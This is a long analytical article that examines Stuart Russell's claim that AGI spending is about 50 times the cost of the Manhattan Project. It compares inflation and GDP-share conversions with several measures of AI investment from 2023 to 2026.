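# Stuart Russell's comparison of AGI spending with the cost of the Manhattan Project

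## What Russell said, and when

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared spending on artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The best-known version comes from his interview with Steven Bartlett on 4 December 2025, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an episode of the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*. Russell put the Manhattan Project's budget at about $20 billion in 2025 dollars. He said "the budget for AGI is going to be a trillion dollars next year", which he described as 50 times bigger.

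Russell's "next year" was 2026. He compared a single year of AI spending with the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, which ran for several years. The difference is easy to miss because he used the word "budget" for both.

### Russell and his terms

Russell earned a degree in physics at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, then joined the faculty at Berkeley. According to the World Economic Forum's profile page *Stuart Russell*, he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence there, wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2025. He is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and has spent years pressing governments to regulate AI. His expertise is in computer science, and the spending figures he cites are other people's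 estimates, as he has at times acknowledged.

Russell's definition of AGI has stayed fairly steady. In testimony to the United States Senate in July 2023, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he described it as machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". Two and a half years later, he gave the German business daily Handelsblatt (2026) almost the same definition, describing systems at least equal to humans in every dimension. He also told Bartlett that AGI should be able to operate robots, since a good part of human intelligence goes into managing a body.

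Russell thinks nobody has built AGI by that definition yet. He told the senators that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were a piece of the puzzle but not AGI themselves. A "budget for AGI" therefore has to mean money spent trying to build it, and how much of the trillion fits that description is a separate question.

The Manhattan Project's name now has a second use in debates about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that a US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-style" effort in 2024, meaning public funding for AI with superhuman abilities. Russell's comparison is about the amounts spent and is unrelated to that proposal.

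### Other yardsticks, 2023 to October 2025

Russell cited large figures for AGI spending well before his first known comparison with the Manhattan Project. On 25 July 2023, he testified at a Senate hearing beside Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, asked whether countermeasures against dangerous AI were within human reach and whether a new federal body should develop them. Russell agreed that such a body should fund the research, but warned that no government agency could match the resources going into the AI systems themselves. He said he had seen figures of roughly $10 billion a month going into AGI startups, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds physics, chemistry, basic biology and many other fields.

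Russell's ratio holds only when the monthly figure is converted to a yearly one, a step he did not state. Ten billion dollars a month is $120 billion a year, and the foundation's yearly budget is roughly a tenth of that. His figure covered startups and appears to exclude whatever Google or Microsoft were spending on their own laboratories and data centres, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an early part of the later trillion dollars.

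Blumenthal brought up the Manhattan Project that afternoon, along with the moon landing, as an example of people achieving what others had thought unthinkable. He was talking about ingenuity and did not mention cost. Russell compared AGI spending with the science budget, so Blumenthal's remark is not a reason to date Russell's Manhattan Project comparison to 2023.

The trillion-dollar figure first appears a year later, in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), a talk Russell gave on 20 July to fellow safety researchers at a meeting convened by the research organisation FAR.AI. He mentioned current talk of investing a trillion dollars in "the next data center generation but one", then remarked that this sounds like a lot of money but isn't. He was comparing it with the value of AGI, which he put at $15 quadrillion or more, at least 15,000 times as much (he had told the Senate at least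 $14 quadrillion). He wanted his audience to see how strongly that value drives investment, and how much harder it becomes to stop or change direction as AGI gets nearer.

In 2024 Russell used the figure of a trillion dollars to show how small the investment was compared with the expected reward, and in 2025 he used it to show how large the investment was compared with anything in the past. These two points are compatible, but the 2024 figure referred to proposals for a later generation of data centres, with no year specified, while the 2025 figure was a forecast for a single year.

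Russell spoke regularly about the scale of investment during 2025. Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First* reports that at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai he called it massive and warned that a bubble could burst if the technology did not pay off quickly. In The AI in Business Podcast's episode *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), which circulates with a machine-written summary of 3 October, he appears to estimate that companies were investing about $500 billion in AGI "in 2024", with a possible doubling in 2025. He also appears to call this the largest investment in science and technology in human history.

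The years in that summary look wrong. Russell, speaking in 2025, may have said $500 billion for that year and perhaps twice that for the next. That would make a trillion dollars for 2026, the figure he gave Bartlett two months later. This is a plausible guess, but anyone who wants to cite the $500 billion should listen to the recording first. The recording would also show whether Russell was already talking about the Manhattan Project. The summary lists "World War II" among the names that came up in the conversation but gives no context, so he may have been talking about something else.

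### The bomb comparison, December 2025

The interview with Bartlett is therefore the earliest securely dated use of the Manhattan Project version, though Russell may have used it before. It came after Bartlett had read out predictions by the heads of AI companies, most of whom expected AGI within about five years. Russell thought it would take longer. He argued that the field didn't understand how to build AGI, even though it already had far more computing power than AGI needs, perhaps a thousand times more. Companies had seized on language models and kept making them bigger, he said, because companies, unlike universities, are very good at spending money. He called the sums "gargantuan" and said they were about to grow.

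Russell then compared the spending with the cost of the Manhattan Project. Earlier in the conversation, he had asked Bartlett to imagine being one of the physicists who watched the first nuclear explosion. He used the comparison to convey the scale of the brute force being applied, while complaining that it was a substitute for ideas. The Diary Of A CEO used the figure in its publicity, which promised listeners an exposé of the "trillion-dollar AI race".

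How reliable is the wording? The published transcript is automatic and has obvious mishearings: the physicists come out as "nuclear visitors", and Amodei's name is wrong. The three figures in the key passage support one another, however. If the software had garbled the 20 billion or the trillion, the division would no longer give 50. The lines that follow are less safe. Someone remarks that history has seen nothing like this, and that it is the biggest technology project ever "by orders of magnitude". The transcript has no speaker labels, and only the run of the conversation suggests that the speaker is Russell. (Fifty-fold is not quite two orders of magnitude, in any case.)

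A second version of the comparison, with different numbers, appeared in *The Times* the same month. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, a profile written after a meeting in London, Whitworth reports Russell's argument that investment in AI is like nothing else in history. The same sentence includes a forecast of £3 trillion by 2028, and the next puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $26 billion in today's money. Neither figure is in quotation marks, so either could have come from Russell or from Whitworth's own research. The $26 billion doesn't match the $20 billion that Russell gave Bartlett. Whitworth doesn't say how many times larger the AI investment is, or whether the £3 trillion is a running total or a yearly rate.

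The pound sign is probably a slip. In *‘We could hit a wall’*, a January 2026 article for *The Guardian*, Milmo (2026) cited an estimate of $2.9 trillion for spending on data centres and converted it to £2.2 trillion. At that exchange rate, £3 trillion would be close to $4 trillion, well above the estimate then in circulation. Russell also gave his own three-trillion figure in dollars a few weeks later. A writer who needs the *Times* figure should check the newspaper itself, since the text also circulates as a blog repost, and should in any case attribute the number to Whitworth.

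### The statements of 2026

In January, Russell made large claims about AI spending without comparing it to the cost of the Manhattan Project. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, Russell told Burda Media's annual conference in Munich that global investment on an unprecedented scale was aimed at capability beyond the human level and not at human control over it. In the interview with Handelsblatt, published on 29 January, he said AI companies admitted that their goal carried a risk of human extinction and were spending *Billionen* (German for trillions) on it. When the interviewer brought up weapons, Russell discussed the effort to keep nuclear arms out of the wrong hands but did not mention what the first ones had cost.

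The multiple of 50 appeared again in February, shortly before the India AI Impact Summit. One account, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, a news report credited to the *Hindustan Times*, paraphrases Russell as estimating that investment is 50 times greater than the Manhattan Project. It quotes him directly on a different number: "If you’re investing $3 trillion… you have to get some substantial return". Russell also described a "thousandfold increase" in the size of the field over a decade, from billions to trillions. The report misstates the title of his textbook twice, which is a reason to be careful with its paraphrases.

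The $3 trillion figure is 150 times the $20 billion Russell used in December, not 50 times. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary dated 13 February of his appearance on the *AI Futures* podcast, gives the period for the $3 trillion as 2026 to 2028. That averages $1 trillion a year, which is 50 times $20 billion. Russell most likely kept his December calculation and quoted the three-year total beside it. If so, "50 times" applies to one year's spending, and printing it next to $3 trillion without saying so mismatches the two.

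The summary and the news report are very likely accounts of a single interview, so they should count as one statement. In both, Russell says that whoever gets AGI first, everyone loses. He also mocks executives who fly on regulated aeroplanes and then complain about regulation, and he blames Chernobyl for ending the growth of nuclear power. In December, Russell told Bartlett what the budget was going to be, but in the February Stellar Moments summary, investment is "already" about 50 times greater. Only the recording can show whether Russell or the summariser changed the tense.

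There are fewer records of the comparison later in the year. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, covered Russell's warnings at the time of the Indian summit, under a headline about the risk of extinction. A few days later, Synapse's *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026) advertised a conversation with him about a "3 trillion dollar bet", but that phrase comes from the organisers' blurb and is not evidence of what he said at the event. In the spring he was paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported his testimony on the dangers of AI and on a "winner-take-all" struggle to control it. The Manhattan Project version of the comparison is therefore on record from December 2025 to February 2026, and the only exact wording comes from the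 interview with Bartlett.

The table lists the statements that carry a figure.

| Date | Setting | AI figure | Yardstick | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Senate subcommittee hearing | About $10 billion a month, to AGI startups | National Science Foundation budget | About 10 |
| 20 July 2024 | Talk to AI safety researchers | $1 trillion, for a future generation of data centres | Value of AGI, at least $15 quadrillion | None given |
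| 3 October 2025 | The AI in Business Podcast, machine-written summary | About $500 billion a year, perhaps doubling; years uncertain | Earlier investments in science and technology | None given |
| 4 December 2025 | The Diary Of A CEO | $1 trillion in 2026 | Manhattan Project, about $20 billion in 2025 dollars | 50 |
| December 2025 | Interview with Whitworth, *The Times* | "£3 trillion" by 2028, probably dollars; not a direct quotation | Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money; not a direct quotation | None given |
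| February 2026 | *AI Futures* podcast, from Stellar Moments and the *Hindustan Times* report | $3 trillion over 2026–2028 | Manhattan Project, no cost given | About 50, in paraphrase |

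## What the Manhattan Project cost in today's money

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, a figure that is not seriously disputed. Its cost in today's money depends on the conversion method. Russell told Bartlett it was $20 billion, the *Times* profile put it at $26 billion, and standard methods give figures from $28 billion to about $270 billion.

### Where the $2 billion went

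The usual breakdown comes from Brookings, a Washington research institute whose study of American nuclear spending led to the 1998 book *Atomic Audit*. It puts the cost at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. The project officially lasted another year, until a civilian agency took over. Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023), which uses US Department of Energy data, gives a total of $2.19 billion. Both figures round to $2 billion.

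The Brookings accounting includes money that two civilian bodies, the National Defense Research Committee and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, spent on early work between 1940 and 1942. It leaves out Project Silverplate, in which the Army Air Forces modified 46 B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs, trained the crews and supported them on Tinian, the Pacific island from which they attacked Japan. Silverplate cost $76 million in 1996 dollars, less than 0.5% of what Brookings counts for the bomb. That figure probably excludes the original price of the aircraft. At roughly $640,000 each, 46 bombers would add $29 million in wartime dollars, under 2% of the total.

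Russell's word "budget" suggests a sum fixed in advance, but the project never really had one, and the $2 billion is what the government ended up spending. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a report for the Congressional Research Service, gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, roughly a fifteenth of the eventual cost. By February 1944 congressional leaders had given the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what the project was for.

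Most of the money went on factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, or 63% of spending to the end of 1945. Two of its plants, K-25 and Y-12, each cost more than the entire plutonium site at Hanford in Washington State, which cost $390 million (21%). Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million (about 4%). Together, Los Alamos, the separate budget line for research and development, and Clinton Laboratories, a research site at Oak Ridge, made up only about 9% of spending.

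The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about 80% of the project's money went on the plants needed to make fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that explode. He thinks this should change how people see the project, because the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. He also reproduces a split between "plant" costs of $1.38 billion and "operations" costs of $508 million. The official history he took the split from doesn't define the two terms, but he guesses that "plant" covers construction and other one-off costs, while "operations" covers wages, electricity and the like.

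If he is right, nearly three-quarters of the money built a production system that could go on making bombs after the war. This is a reason to be wary of the Brookings average of $5 billion per device, in 1996 dollars, for the four devices produced by August 1945, since a fifth would have cost far less. The large share spent on production also makes the project more like building data centres than its reputation as a gathering of physicists suggests.

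### Converting by prices

A price index tracks the cost of a range of goods and services over time. To restate an old cost, one multiplies it by the ratio of the index in the later year to the index in the earlier one:

cost in 2025 dollars = cost in 1945 dollars × (2025 index ÷ 1945 index)

The consumer price index follows what households buy. It stood at 18.0 in 1945 and 321.9 in 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, a table from one of America's regional central banks. That gives:

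$2 billion × (321.9 ÷ 18.0) = $35.8 billion

Consumer prices in October 2026 were about 5% above their 2025 average, according to monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That brings the Manhattan Project's cost to roughly $37.5 billion.

The GDP deflator covers the prices of everything the economy produces, including machinery, buildings and government services as well as consumer goods. The series is available in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)* has values of 9.120 for 1945 and 128.986 for 2025, so the conversion is:

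$2 billion × (128.986 ÷ 9.120) = $28.3 billion

The two results differ by more than $7 billion because consumer prices have risen almost eighteenfold since 1945, while the deflator has risen only about fourteenfold. The two indexes cover different goods and combine prices differently. The deflator seems the more natural choice for a programme that bought steel, pumps and construction labour. But most online inflation calculators use the consumer index, and anyone asking how much household purchasing power the project used up has good reason to prefer it.

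Treating the whole $2 billion as 1945 money is a simplification, since the government spent it over several years. Using 1944 dollars instead, because Brookings lists that as the year of heaviest spending, raises either result by less than 3%.

Neither index shows what it would cost to build the same plants today. Wellerstein tried to get closer to that by using an index of production workers' labour costs, reasoning that most of the work was construction, and arrived at $30 billion in 2012 dollars. For that year, consumer prices would have given about $24 billion and the deflator about $19 billion. Adjusting his figure to 2025 with either price index gives roughly $42 billion, though it would be more consistent to use his labour index for those years too. Even his method assumes that builders would need as many hours of work as they did in the 1940s, whereas a modern enrichment plant would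 use different technology.

### Converting by share of the economy

Price indexes leave out the growth of the economy. The United States produces far more than it did in 1945, so a bill of $30 billion is much easier to pay now than its equivalent was then. To measure the burden on the country, one divides the old cost by the GDP of its time and applies the same share to GDP today:

equivalent cost in 2025 = cost in 1945 dollars × (2025 GDP ÷ 1945 GDP)

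FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)* puts the output of the American economy at $228.0 billion in 1945. For 2025, FRED has $30,762 billion. Two billion dollars was 0.88% of the first figure, and the same share of the second is:

$2 billion × (30,762 ÷ 228.0) = about $270 billion

The $270 billion figure is between seven and ten times the result of adjusting for prices alone. It is what a country would have to give up today to spend the same fraction of one year's output, not what the pumps and concrete would cost. The figure also grows with the economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows output in current dollars growing at an annual rate of 6.2%, and a year at that pace would add about $17 billion.

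A weakness of the calculation is that it compares several years of spending with one year of output. Some writers avoid this by looking only at the project's most expensive year. Stine calculates that spending that year reached 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal outlays. Berg and Ho (2025) use the same 0.4% in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, to estimate how much a government-led AI programme might spend. They write that 0.4% of GDP was about $122 billion in July 2025.

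Sources differ on which year spending peaked. Stine's notes give 1946, Brookings gives 1944, and Statista shows monthly spending at its highest in the middle of 1944. The 1946 date is hard to believe, because the totals to the end of 1945 and the end of 1946 differ by only about $300 million, little more than 0.1% of GDP. Stine may be counting fiscal years, or money granted rather than money spent. The 0.4% figure looks reasonable for 1944. FRED's *Gross National Product*, a measure very close to GDP, gives $224.8 billion for that year, and 0.4% of that is $0.9 billion, a little under half of the project's whole cost.

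The $122 billion figure is the equivalent of a single year's spending, while the $270 billion figure covers the whole project. Quoting the lower figure as "the cost of the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP" leaves out more than half of the project's cost.

The Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the moon, shows how much the choice of method can matter. Using the GDP price index, Stine puts Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, against $22 billion for the Manhattan Project. By that measure the moon landings cost more than four times as much. In their peak years, however, each took 0.4% of GDP. Apollo went on for 14 fiscal years instead of five, in a much larger economy. (Berg and Ho give a peak of 0.8% for the Apollo era, but their figure covers all of NASA.)

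Even as a share of GDP, the bomb's cost can seem a heavier burden than it was at the time, because the United States was already spending on a scale it has not approached since. Brookings puts the total American cost of the Second World War at about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars. The bomb project's $20 billion was about 0.6% of that, and less than a third of what the country spent on tanks.

### Where Russell's $20 billion may have come from

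Russell gave the cost as $20 billion in 2025 dollars, but the two official price indexes give figures 40% to 80% higher. Scaling the cost by its share of GDP would give a much higher figure still. Understating the bomb's cost makes AI spending look larger by comparison, so the error favours Russell's point.

The most likely explanation is that he, or a source he relied on, mistook a figure in 1996 dollars for one in current dollars. Brookings gives exactly $20 billion for spending through August 1945. Its figures are all in constant 1996 dollars, but someone copying the number could easily miss the note about this at the top of the page. Consumer prices roughly doubled from 1996 to 2025, so that $20 billion is about $41 billion in 2025 dollars, or $38 billion by the deflator.

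Those updated figures are higher than the direct conversions from 1945 because Brookings made an unusually large adjustment for inflation, multiplying wartime costs by about 11.4 to reach 1996 dollars. Consumer prices had risen only 8.9-fold since 1944, and the deflator 7.7-fold. Brookings might have used an index of construction or military costs, which could explain the difference. Adjusted by consumer prices, the $1.89 billion would have been about $17 billion in 1996 dollars.

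Russell's figure may come from Brookings, which it matches, but he named no source when he spoke to Bartlett, and he could have reached a number as round as $20 billion in other ways. The $2 billion spent by 1945 was worth $20 billion in 2002 by consumer prices and in about 2011 by the deflator, so an article from either year could have printed the figure correctly and then gone out of date. Someone might also have rounded down Stine's $22 billion, which is in 2008 dollars, or Russell may have just multiplied $2 billion by ten. Applying the deflator to the plant costs alone, without operations, even gives close to $20 billion in 2025 dollars, but nothing in the interview suggests that he meant to do so. The figure is therefore likely to be an outdated conversion, and Brookings is the best candidate for its source, but nobody has established either.

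The *Times* figure of $26 billion is easier to defend. Multiplying the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945 by the rise in the deflator up to 2024 gives $26.0 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but the figure is a reasonable conversion and only a year out of date.

### The possible present-day costs

The figures below are for the whole project unless marked otherwise. Russell's claim was about "2025 dollars", so the first two figures are the ones to use for it.

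- **GDP deflator:** about $28 billion in 2025 dollars.
- **Consumer prices:** about $36 billion in 2025 dollars, or $37.5 billion at the prices of October 2026.
- **Brookings' $20 billion, updated from 1996:** $38 billion to $41 billion in 2025 dollars, for spending through August 1945.
- **Wellerstein's labour-cost figure, updated from 2012:** about $42 billion in 2025 dollars, for spending through December 1945.
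- **Peak year only, as a share of GDP:** about $122 billion in the economy of mid-2025.
- **Whole cost, as a share of one year's GDP:** about $270 billion in the economy of 2025.

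## What counts as spending on AGI, and how large the multiple is

AGI spending is harder to measure than the cost of the Manhattan Project, because no company reports a budget for AGI. People use "AI investment" for at least four quantities. From widest to narrowest, they are total corporate investment in AI, capital spending by the hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres), the part of that spending meant for AI, and the research and training budgets of the frontier developers, which build the most capable models. The widest is around a trillion dollars a year, and the narrowest is roughly a tenth of that.

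### Four quantities called "AI investment"

All corporate investment in AI includes companies' spending worldwide on data centres, chips, research staff, stakes in startups and takeovers. Nobody publishes a clean total. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, counts deals (funding rounds, mergers, share sales) and puts them at about $580 billion worldwide in 2025. That figure excludes what companies such as Amazon and Google spend on their own data centres, but includes takeovers, in which money passes between shareholders and may not pay for anything new.

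Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that worldwide capital expenditure on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Goldman Sachs expects spending to total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, including power supply. That averages nearly $1.3 trillion a year.

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure is much better documented, since listed companies report it every quarter. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Their October guidance for the whole year totals $720 billion to $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft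 and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also puts the year's total above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years ago. Summer forecasts that also included Oracle ranged from about $730 billion to $800 billion.

Some of this money, such as what Amazon spends on warehouses, has nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion. Google told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending went on technical infrastructure for AI, but gave no percentage. If Amazon's split holds all year, excluding its spending beyond AWS lowers the four-company total by about 11%, to roughly $650 billion, which still includes ordinary cloud computing. If three-quarters of the full total is for AI, the figure is about $550 billion. AI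 spending probably lies between those two figures, but the companies' accounts don't contain enough detail to confirm this.

The phrase "budget for AGI" most naturally describes what frontier developers spend on research and training. OpenAI's figures are the firmest. The company spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, according to its audited accounts as reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The *Financial Times* confirmed the 2025 figure, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). For 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models. This may prove too low, since The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026)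 describes a sharp acceleration in spending in the second half of the year.

The term "training" is imprecise here because most of the computing that developers use for research goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.

Anthropic's spending is growing even faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. The filing for its stock market listing shows that costs have risen since then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion in that quarter alone. Sacra, which researches private companies, says $9.9 billion of this was for computing and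 infrastructure, bringing spending in that category to $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year.

Part of the increase reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, which attributes the increase to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher cost than under long contracts. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic's computing bill for 2026 will be nearly $29 billion. Research might account for half of that, or about $14 billion.

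Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) don't publish comparable research budgets, but their computing capacity allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million and the five developers together to about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as many. If all five spent on training in proportion to their chips, OpenAI's planned $32 billion for 2026 would imply about $110 billion for the group. This method is crude. It gives about $22 billion for Anthropic, well above the $14 billion suggested by the company's accounts, and the developers' shares of capacity have shifted since December 2025.

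A separate calculation gives an upper limit. Epoch AI thinks the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing that year about evenly between research and serving users. If the others did the same, frontier research took less than a quarter of the total, or less than $250 billion out of a trillion. This limit is well above $110 billion partly because capital expenditure includes the full price of servers that last several years (six, in Google's accounts), while a developer that rents its chips pays year by year.

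### Checking Russell's figures

Russell's 2023 figure looks too high. He told the Senate that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, or $120 billion a year. The AI Index recorded about $96 billion of private investment that year in all AI companies, most of which weren't trying to build AGI. Generative AI, the category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, received about $25 billion. Russell said only that he had seen such figures, and he may have had a broader total in mind, such as the AI Index's $189 billion for 2023, which includes mergers and share sales.

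The figure of $500 billion a year in the October 2025 podcast summary is easier to defend if the summary gave the wrong year. Fitzgerald's figures imply a total of about $250 billion for the four largest spenders in 2024. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers' spending has been growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, the four would have spent about $425 billion in 2025. So $500 billion is plausible for 2025 if smaller companies are included, but far too high for 2024.

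In December 2025, Russell predicted spending of a trillion dollars for 2026. The four companies were then planning to spend much less. Their guidance the following month came to a little over $640 billion, and they later raised it to more than $720 billion, still about a quarter short of a trillion. Adding Oracle doesn't close the gap. But Russell never said whose spending he meant, and Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world is close to his number. That estimate is an annual rate of nearly a trillion, reached while spending is still climbing, so the total for the calendar year would be smaller. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone will probably reach a trillion in 2027. Russell was therefore roughly right about the world's spending on AI infrastructure, and about a year early if he meant the largest companies.

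His later figure of $3 trillion probably comes from Morgan Stanley, whose estimate of $2.9 trillion for data centres through 2028 Milmo cited in *The Guardian*. The amounts are nearly the same and both periods end in 2028, but the starting years may differ. Morgan Stanley began its count in 2025, so its total covers four years and averages about $725 billion a year, or 36 times Russell's $20 billion. The multiple of 50 depends on the shorter period in the Stellar Moments summary, 2026 to 2028.

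The shorter period is now more believable than when the bank published its estimate. If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, they will need less than $1.3 trillion in 2028 to reach a total of $3 trillion by themselves.

In February, Russell also described a thousandfold increase in the field's size over a decade. OpenAI's computing bill has grown by more than that. According to Quartz (2026), the company spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

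### Is it really spending on AGI?

One objection to the trillion-dollar figure is that most of the money pays for things other than AGI. Data centres run chatbots for paying customers, host other companies' software and choose which advertisements people see. Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates for mid-2025 had Meta using about half of its AI computing to recommend posts and advertisements. These companies also don't describe the money to investors as an AGI budget. Fitzgerald counts how often each one mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and the October count was zero for both Amazon and Google.

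Most of the Manhattan Project's money also went on industrial plant and very little on research, which gives Russell's defenders a fair answer to anyone who says buildings and machines shouldn't count. The complaint about purpose still stands, because the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford existed to make material for bombs, whereas a data centre that serves advertisements would be worth building even if nobody had ever thought of AGI.

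A better reply is that the uses are hard to separate, because developers can use much of the same hardware for research or for customers, and the customers' money helps pay for the research. According to Epoch AI's figures, the share of OpenAI's computing budget that went to training and research fell from about 70% in 2024 to about half in 2025, but its research budget more than doubled. The frontier developers may also come to use a much larger share of the world's AI computing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and grow a third faster than the industry as a whole, reaching about 80% within five years. If anything like that happens, treating the whole build-out as AGI spending will be less of an exaggeration than it is today.

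### Counting the same money twice

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, according to Zitron, including $10.6 billion that it booked as research and development. Microsoft's capital expenditure had already paid for data centres and chips of the kind OpenAI was renting. Adding OpenAI's research budget to Microsoft's capital expenditure therefore counts much of the same computing twice. If OpenAI pays the rent with money raised from investors, and the total also includes startup funding, the same computing may be counted three times. Renting between rivals complicates the count further. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centres that xAI built for itself.

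Long-term commitments are even easier to misuse. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, including $121 billion with Google's cloud business. Google has $924 billion of its own purchase commitments, some of them for the equipment it will need to serve customers like Anthropic. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a company presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). These three sums add up to nearly $2.7 trillion, but they overlap and cover different periods, in Anthropic's case about two decades.

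Russell's trillion avoids double counting if it covers only capital expenditure, because each data centre then counts once, when it is built. But he called the figure a "budget" and didn't say what it included.

### One year against a whole project, the world against one country

Comparing one year of AI spending with the cost of the whole Manhattan Project gives a smaller multiple than comparing one year of each. The project spent about $0.9 billion in 1944, its most expensive year, which is between $13 billion and $16 billion in 2025 dollars. The $730 billion that four companies are spending in 2026 is about 45 to 55 times as much. Russell's "50 times" is therefore close to right for a year-against-year comparison, though he didn't make that comparison.

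Comparing totals has a similar effect. Three trillion dollars over three years would be about 85 to 105 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation.

The objection about geography does weaken Russell's comparison, because his trillion-dollar figure matches a worldwide estimate, while the Manhattan Project drew on the American economy. Epoch AI points out that a trillion dollars is about 3% of American GDP but slightly less than 1% of the world's output. The Manhattan Project's entire cost was 0.88% of one year's American GDP, so a year of AI investment takes about the same share of the world's output as the whole project took of America's.

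Counting only the four hyperscalers' spending avoids most of this problem, because all four are American. Their $730 billion is about 2.4% of American GDP in 2025, roughly six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. But they also earn and build abroad, so American GDP is a rather small denominator for them.

### The grid of multiples

The grid below divides four AI figures by three versions of the Manhattan Project's total cost: Russell's $20 billion, an inflation-adjusted $28 billion to $36 billion, and the $270 billion that would be the same share of GDP today.

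| AI spending in one year | Over $20 billion | Over $28–36 billion (prices) | Over $270 billion (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion: Russell's figure for 2026 | 50 | 28–35 | 3.7 |
| $730 billion: capital expenditure of four companies, 2026 guidance | 37 | 20–26 | 2.7 |
| $110 billion: research and training at five frontier developers, 2026, rough estimate | 5.5 | 3–4 | 0.4 |
| $19 billion: OpenAI's research and development, 2025, audited | About 1 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.07 |

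In the first two rows, AI spending does "dwarf" the Manhattan Project in dollar terms. It is at least 20 times the project's cost, whether one uses Russell's $20 billion or a proper adjustment for inflation. As a share of the economy, the same spending is about three or four times the project's cost, which is a lot for a single year but hardly dwarfs it.

The research budgets don't support the word at all. Five developers together are probably spending a few times what the bomb cost in today's prices, but less than half of its equivalent as a share of GDP. At the upper limit of $250 billion, the multiple would be between 7 and 9 on prices and just below 1 on GDP. OpenAI alone, shown in the last row, spent more than half as much on research in 2025 as the entire Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for prices.

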